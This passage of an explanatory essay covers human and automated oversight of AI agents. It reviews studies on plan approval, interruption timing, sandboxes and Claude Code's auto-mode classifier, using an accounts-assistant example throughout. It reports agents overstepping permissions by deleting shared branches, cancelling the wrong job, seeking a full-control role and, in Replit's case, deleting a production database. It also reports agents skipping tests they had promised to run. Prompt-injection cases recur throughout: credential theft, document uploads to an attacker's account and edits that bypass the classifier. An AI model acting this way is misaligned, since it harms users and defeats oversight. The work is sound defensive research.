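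A prompt injection can also change an agent's behaviour after the user has approved its plan, because the agent usually writes the plan before it has read all the material for the job. In the invoice example, the user would have been right to approve a plan to add up the invoices and send the totals to the auditor. The plan would still be useful later for comparison with the final request.

In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied how developers review plans. Of the ten practitioners they interviewed first, six described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One had got used to pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes", which suggests that plan review can become a habit too.

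The researchers then built a tool that marks the assumptions in a plan, shows the evidence for each one, and lets the developer comment on any part. Sixteen developers planned one new feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With the new tool:

- they spent 18.0 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8.2;
- they made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6;
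- they were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, at 3.88 on a five-point scale compared with 3.38;
- they did no better on a short quiz about the plan and the program.

Together, the last two results resemble the false confidence in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. But the extra willingness may have been reasonable here. The developers had asked for more safeguards, and a three-question quiz from memory is a crude measure of understanding. Felder and colleagues planted no harmful plans, so their study can't show whether the tool would help anyone refuse one.

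After the study, agents carried out all 32 approved plans without supervision, and the researchers checked whether they followed 51 specific requests that developers had added. Agents followed 31 of the 33 requests made with the new tool and 11 of the 18 made with ordinary plan mode. Most of the seven failures with plan mode were tests or final checks that the agent had said it would run but never did. In one of the two failures with the new tool, the agent used a method that the approved plan had ruled out.

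The developers asked for different things with each tool, so we may learn little about the tools from the gap between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18. But the failures show that an accepted plan doesn't bind the agent. Software can compare a payment with the approved one, digit by digit, but it can't check actions against a paragraph of intentions that precisely. Felder and colleagues recommend asking for approval again when the scope or assumptions of a plan change, which helps when the agent reports the change. For unreported changes, the system needs a separate check before any action that could do serious harm.

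The choice of oversight strategy may affect how often users encounter an agent's problematic actions more than it affects their ability to correct them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study that found this when comparing strategies for agents that operate a computer.

### When to interrupt, and what to show

An agent can pause for approval at a few chosen points, a middle course between asking once at the start and asking at every step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing those points as a problem of saving time. Every check takes the user a little time. Without checks, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to find the mistake, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. The paper's model chooses the pauses that should minimize the total time.

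In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54 percent less time with these pauses than with one check at the end, and 39 of the participants preferred the pauses. This is good evidence that a few well-placed interruptions need not slow people down. The study measured only time and preference, so it does not show that people catch more harm.

The model also treats mistakes as reversible. The user can correct a wrong cell in a spreadsheet before anyone relies on it, but once the auditor has the raw invoice rows, the user cannot take them back. An agent should therefore pause before an irreversible action, even if skipping the pause would save time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists flagging irreversible actions as a feature of human oversight.

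A well-timed pause works better than continuous watching. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent as it used websites fell for manipulative designs less often in 14 of 16 tasks. This was partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, which would cause many false refusals in ordinary work. They also focused so hard on following the agent that they paid less attention to the web page, where the manipulation was.

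An interruption works better if the person can check the problem quickly. In *Are You Sure?*, a warning window helped far more with a misspelling on the screen than with a taxi fare that people had to look up elsewhere. A general warning to be careful would be nearly useless to the clerk. A helpful prompt might show her that the company has never paid this account, along with the account it used for the last invoice and the supplier's phone number from the company's own records. She could then confirm the change by phone in a few minutes.

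The case for this design rests more on argument than on evidence. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier experiments on AI advice in which explanations could make people rely too much on the AI unless the explanations also made its answer easier to verify. Those experiments did not involve payment approvals or phone calls to suppliers.

### Choosing the right approver

Even the best approval screen won't help an approver who lacks the knowledge to use it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners in the programming language fixed 16.7 percent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 percent and advanced programmers 57.1 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact percentages are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. But the pattern suggests that knowledge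 of the work should count for more than experience with AI agents when choosing an approver.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with *Are You Sure?*, in which technical professionals noticed no more attacks than other people. That study counted anyone who worked in IT as a technical professional, while Dissanayake and colleagues asked about skill in the language of the task. A person's job title is probably a poor guide to whether they can judge a particular action.

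A person can know the work well without knowing what the user wanted. The person who told the agent to send only summary totals can judge the auditor's file better than a more senior programmer who never saw that instruction. Whoever approves a supplier's new account needs to be able to contact the supplier. The finance director has more authority than the clerk but may know less about the account, so sending her all the large payments may not lead to better decisions.

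*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That support should include time, because an expert who has to clear forty requests in a morning won't read them.

These reasons support matching approvers to decisions, but they don't measure how much it helps. To test that directly, researchers could give the same harmful requests to the person who set the task, a subject expert and a manager, and compare how many each refused.

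### Planting harmless test requests

A company can find out how its own approvers perform by occasionally showing them a request that looks harmful but can't do anything. Anthropic's experiment did this by changing only the text on the screen. For the accounts assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The software creates a false payment request, such as one to a new account with no supporting call to the supplier.
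2. It shows the request on the ordinary approval screen, among real ones.
3. It records the clerk's answer and cancels the request whatever she answers.
4. It tells her that the request was a test, and what should have given it away.

The company also needs to test clerks with unusual but legitimate requests, such as one from a supplier that really has changed banks. Otherwise, a clerk could get full marks by refusing anything odd.

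The company can learn a fair amount about its approval process from planted requests, but little about any one clerk. If a clerk refuses 12 of 20 planted requests, her measured catch rate is 60 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 percent. At one test a week, 20 tests take nearly five months. Ten clerks would produce 200 results in the same time, enough to narrow the range for the department to about 53 to 67 percent. More frequent tests would give faster results, but they would also change what is being measured, because harmful requests would no longer be rare.

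The results also depend on how closely the tests imitate real attacks. Everybody would question a £1 million payment to an unknown firm, so that test would not show how carefully people check ordinary requests. A better test would resemble the thief's request for £8,400 in the name of a company that had been a supplier for six years.

It is less clear whether planted requests make people more careful. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, including the defects they had missed. The share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 27.8 percent to 51.4 percent. Every participant received this feedback, so the improvement may have come from practice instead.

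Any alertness from a planted request may also be brief. Some of the agent's mistakes were obvious because they made the automatic checks fail. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after an obvious mistake, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. Still, the result gives little reason to expect one planted request to keep a clerk alert for the rest of the week.

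The stronger reason for planting requests is therefore to measure how well the approval step works. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues for judging oversight by what people detect, how well they intervene and how much time and effort they spend, rather than by whether an approval button exists. A department that catches 15 percent of its planted requests knows that its approval step offers little protection, and can change the screen or move the decision to someone else before a thief exploits the weakness. If it punishes the clerks instead, they will probably start refusing every unfamiliar request, including legitimate ones from suppliers.

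## Asking people less often by using limits, standing rules and automated reviewers

People have little time to read approval prompts properly. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous, and a person spends half a minute on each. That takes about 83 hours. If software settled 9,700 of the harmless requests, the person could spend five minutes on each of the other 300 and finish in 25 hours. One in 30 of the requests they reviewed would then be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which would also give them more reason to stay alert.

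This only works if all 10 dangerous requests are among the 300, because nobody reviews the requests that software allows. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common way to sort them. Software first blocks actions that should never happen, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do.

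### Limits on what an agent can reach

A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files a program can change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why a sandbox needs both kinds of limit. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any file it can read. It could also escape the sandbox by tampering with the system if there were no file limit. Both limits also cover every program that a command starts, so they still apply when "npm run" launches a script that nobody has read.

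An agent in a sandbox can work without asking permission, except when it needs to reach something outside. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40 percent less often than unsandboxed ones. The two companies counted different things, and neither reports whether harm also fell.

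Credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program use a service) can be limited in the same way. In the web version of Claude Code, the user's real login for the code repository never enters the sandbox. The agent holds a restricted substitute, and a separate program checks where the agent is sending code before attaching the real login. The accounts assistant could hold a bank token that lets it prepare payments but not release them.

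Limits like these work even when nobody recognises an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code malicious instructions. Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that checks whether an action matches the user's request would not have flagged this, because the user had made the request. Keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocking the outside server would still have stopped the theft.

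But an agent can still leak data through a destination it is permitted to contact. Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, needed to contact Anthropic's servers. An outside report showed that a malicious file could get it to upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The sandbox didn't block the upload because it was meant to allow traffic to them. Anthropic fixed this by accepting only requests that carry the session's own token.

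A sandbox may also not cover everything an agent does. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, while the agent's file tools and its connectors to other services run outside it. If the accounts assistant can release payments, a sandbox won't stop it from sending one to a thief's account instead of a supplier's, because both payments use the same permitted connection to the bank.

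### Running an action first and undoing it if it is harmful

If software can reverse an action, a reviewer can judge what the action did instead of guessing from its description. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a system called Caper that does this for shell commands:

1. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, which has no internet connection.
2. It runs the command and records which files changed, which sensitive files the command read and which servers it tried to contact.
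3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's task.
4. If the model approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without any approval step, 71.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8 percent with Caper. Caper blocked the command in only 1.0 percent of the harmless versions.

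The record of effects accounted for most of the reduction in false refusals. When the same model judged from the conversation alone, harm rose to 17.6 percent and the model blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless twins. It could identify commands that might be dangerous, but not which ones actually were. Asking it to predict the effects from the files reduced harm to 3.9 percent but left false refusals at 61.8 percent.

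Caper can undo changes only inside its own workspace. It cannot recall an e-mail or rehearse a bank transfer to see who gets the money. Wu and colleagues also did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

A company can make some outside actions temporarily reversible by delaying them. If the bank holds each payment for a day, the company can cancel a bad one before it goes out, much as a compulsory delay could have helped Drift. But somebody still has to look at the held payments, and a supplier may have to wait a day longer.

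### Why user-written rules stopped fewer unwanted actions

A person can write a standing rule calmly, before an agent is waiting for an answer, which sounds safer than deciding prompt by prompt. In August 2026, Yan tested this idea on 113 people, who all supervised the simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping mentioned earlier. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond its tasks.

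The 34 people who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unwanted ones. Another 44 saw only ten actions that a model had picked out. These included all seven unwanted ones, of which they blocked 53.9 percent. The last 35 first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

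The people who wrote rules blocked only 39.6 percent of the unwanted actions. After adjustment, the gap with the group that approved everything was 20.1 percentage points (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the group helped by the model was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Most of the rules did not decide anything. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the decision simply came back to them later:

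| Rule that applied | Unwanted actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 199 | 133, after the user approved | 66 |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 148 | 97 |

Users had therefore approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that ran. The "never" rules worked every time, but there were only 16.

People had a good reason to avoid "never" in three of the four categories, which were broad enough to include actions they wanted. A ban on all spending, for example, would have blocked the ride to the airport that they had asked for. But 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for reading private information, even though both actions in that category were unwanted. They couldn't know in advance what the agent would try to read.

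People who had written rules approved 66.8 percent of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 percent in the group that saw every action. This difference is harder to explain. Part of it could come from selection, since the wariest people chose "never" and so had fewer chances to refuse. Selection can't explain the whole gap, because unwanted actions ran more often in the group with rules even when the "never" rules are counted. Tiredness is also an unlikely cause, as these participants answered about 11 prompts each and the others answered 18. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the dangerous requests, but Yan's study was not designed to test that.

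Some of the unwanted actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. All 31 rule-writers who were asked allowed that call, as did most people in the other groups, but the pattern is the same without it. Participants had nothing real at stake. Yan recruited more than half of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar among the people assigned at random.

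The rules saved less time than the drop in prompts suggests. Participants who wrote rules spent 129 seconds on decisions, including the time to write the rules, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

### Writing rules that settle something

Yan suggests narrower rules, based on details such as the recipient or the amount. Under the rule "Ask before spending money", the clerk has to decide on every payment. A rule such as "Pay invoices under £250 that match an order, but only to the account we already have on record" lets the agent make most small payments without asking, and software can check its conditions exactly.

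Yan also suggests that the system notice repeated approvals and propose a rule for the user to confirm. The danger, as Salerno and colleagues warned, is that hurried approvals then become permanent. Wang and colleagues similarly object that "always allow" buttons widen an agent's permissions with each click, while nothing narrows them again. They cite the agent from Replit, a coding platform, that deleted a production database in July 2025. An overly broad set-up had given it write access during development work. If rules had an expiry date, somebody would at least have to reconsider them.

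Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a program that used a model to sort an agent's tools into categories from their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked, and it blocked 4 percent that it should have let through. This problem did not affect the participants' rules, because Yan had sorted the 18 actions by hand. A rule about an account number is safer because software can compare two numbers without interpreting anything.

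### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

An automated reviewer can handle cases that no rule foresaw. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a second model called the classifier. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps the following week, which extends it well beyond programmers. Anthropic's current documentation gives the order of decisions, slightly simplified here:

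1. Claude Code checks the action against the user's own rules. "Deny" blocks it, "ask" brings up a prompt and a narrow "allow" usually lets it run. Auto mode suspends allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run any code.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, mostly go ahead without review. Certain protected files are an exception.
3. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
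4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way to do the job.

The classifier mainly receives the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hidden instructions. As a result, the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. A reviewer built this way for the accounts assistant would receive the new account number but not the e-mail that supplied it.

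The classifier had two stages when Anthropic described it in March 2026. A fast first stage gave a yes or no and leaned towards blocking, which stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower second stage then reasoned about the actions the first had flagged. This cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4 percent, but the classifier also missed 17 percent of real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions, up from 6.6 percent.

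By default, the classifier blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, deleting cloud storage in bulk, granting people access rights and permanently destroying files that existed before the session. The user can lift many of these blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. For example, to allow a force-push, which overwrites a shared history of the code, the user has to say which branch it applies to, not just "you can force-push".

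In auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets somewhere external, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organisations can add their own absolute refusals.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, and Claude Code shows its ordinary prompts again until the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent carries on with other work. Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier fails to return a result.

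### How often the classifier misses danger

Anthropic measured the 17 percent miss rate on only 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Other tests have produced very different results. For the most severe test, reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the goal clear but left open how far the agent could go.

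| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Real overstepping by Claude at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, before and after changes | 12%, then 7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous requests (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% |

Ji and colleagues consider their result consistent with Anthropic's because they tested a much harder kind of request. More than a third of the 253 actions they studied never reached the classifier because they were edits to files in the project. Agents sometimes edited a file to do something that the classifier would have reviewed if they had used a command. Among the 160 actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the harmless ones. Anthropic has changed the classifier since the test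 in April 2026, but most edits inside the project still skip it.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic the successful ones. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The drop in misses from 12 to 7 percent was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had been shown, so a separate set that Apollo kept back provides better evidence. On that set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught.

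Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested prompt injection in July 2026. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode added little, however, because the models resisted almost all the attacks on their own. With no permission prompts and no classifier, the attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average. The attackers had also tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. The automated reviewer in Codex made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 percent.

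Wu and colleagues also tested auto mode, which had great difficulty with commands whose effects were hidden. Harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the 102 dangerous tasks. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, keeping the same agent and reviewing model, the figure fell to 6.9 percent. Neither model was Anthropic's, so the 62.7 percent doesn't measure the product as sold. But a better model would face the same obstacle if it saw only "python3 setup.py", because the text of the command does not contain the danger.

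### Fewer harmful sessions among those flagged

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using data from users who had agreed to share it. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm meant that an action the user had not explicitly requested did damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

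Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so Anthropic's percentages could differ even if manual and auto mode sessions were equally dangerous. For example, serious harm might occur in five of 10,000 sessions of each type. If the safety systems flagged 79 manual sessions and 208 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent and 2.4 percent, the same as Anthropic's. There is no evidence that this happened, but nobody can rule it out without knowing how many sessions each percentage is based on.

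Users also choose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work that could cause serious harm, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

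### Whether a model should review a model

Anthropic ran or commissioned all of the favourable tests, and Willison wants more independent confirmation. Leading models have proved so good at getting through firewalls when they think their instructions come from a credible source that he is putting more effort into finding ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to run. Caper's results suggest he is right about reviewers that only read commands.

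Wang and colleagues object to using a model to guard an agent, because a deceptive text that fools the agent may also fool the model. Withholding web pages and files from the classifier partly addresses this, since the deceptive text can't reach it directly, but it doesn't help if both models have learned the same wrong idea of what is normal. Claude Code's classifier is a Claude model by default, and none of these tests measures how often the agent and the classifier make the same mistake.

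For everyday work, though, the realistic alternative is a person who has been approving requests for hours. An 11 percent miss rate compares well with the 86.4 percent of planted commands that the testers approved. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, because a single miss there would do serious harm. It wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such changes.

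Some of its customers have set similar limits. Vorwerck reports that a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, personally checks the code reviews that Claude writes on his behalf. Both accounts come from satisfied customers the vendor selected, but the choices are sensible because nobody can unsend a message. The advice relies on people reviewing actions well when they see only the important ones, which depends on what the screen shows and who the approver is as much as on the number of prompts.

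### Deciding what the user allowed

In most of the 17 percent of cases that the classifier missed, it identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as permitted by the user. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

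Agents go beyond the permission they are given in the same way. One of Anthropic's users asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and it began deleting copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. Claude was also supposed to set up read-only access to billing records, but tried to use a role with full control of the account. The classifier caught that attempt because "read-only" gave it a definite limit to check the role against.

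Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push" or "wait until I review". The classifier then blocks matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit may be lost if Claude Code removes the message containing it when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

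Telling the accounts assistant to "get the overdue invoices sorted today" is just as ambiguous. It could mean paying them, including the one with the new account number, or only preparing the payments. A better reviewer might notice the ambiguity, but someone at the company has to say which was meant.

### Sorting the accounts assistant's actions

The company can settle most of this in advance by listing what the assistant does and asking whether anyone could undo each action and how much the company could lose from it. The limits below are invented, and a larger company would choose higher ones.

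| Action | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and match them to orders | Nothing to undo | None, if the data stays inside | Runs |
| Prepare a payment | Yes, by deleting it | None until it is released | Runs |
| Pay a matched invoice of up to £250 to the account on record | Usually, if the supplier returns the money | £5,000 a week, enforced by a cap | Runs |
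| Pay a larger matched invoice to the account on record | Usually, but slowly | The whole payment | Clerk approves up to £10,000, finance director above that |
| Pay an account that is not on record | Rarely | The whole payment | Software refuses |
| Change a supplier's account number | The record, yes; money already sent, rarely | Every later payment to that supplier | Clerk does it after phoning the supplier |
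| Send a standard acknowledgement to a supplier's address on record | No | Very little | Runs |
| Send any other e-mail outside the company | No | Whatever information is in it | Automated reviewer first, then the clerk |

Changing an account number moves no money by itself, but if the packaging firm bills £8,400 every month, a false number left in the record for a year would divert about £100,000. The clerk should therefore spend more time on that change than on any single payment she approves.

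Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions in a week, including 15 larger payments, two account changes and three unusual e-mails. If it asks only about these, people have 20 decisions to make. If it asked about every action, they would have 1,000, and the account changes would look much like the rest.

The software now blocks the thief's invoice without anyone having to be alert, even if the e-mail fooled the assistant. When the assistant proposes to pay £8,400 to the new account, the software compares the account number with the supplier's record, finds no match and blocks the payment. The clerk then receives the request as a change of account, which she can't complete without phoning the supplier on the number the company already has.

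Small payments still carry some risk. For example, the assistant might pay the same invoice twice without prompting anyone. The money would go to a real supplier who could return it, and the cap limits the total to £5,000 a week. The company's total possible loss depends on how soon someone compares the payments with the suppliers' statements, so a company that checks quarterly should set a lower cap than one that checks weekly.

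The assistant must not be able to edit this table or the supplier records behind it. Claude Code's classifier similarly blocks Claude from typing into its own control window, where it could change its own permissions. For the accounts assistant, the company can use a simpler limit, a login that can read the rules but not change them.
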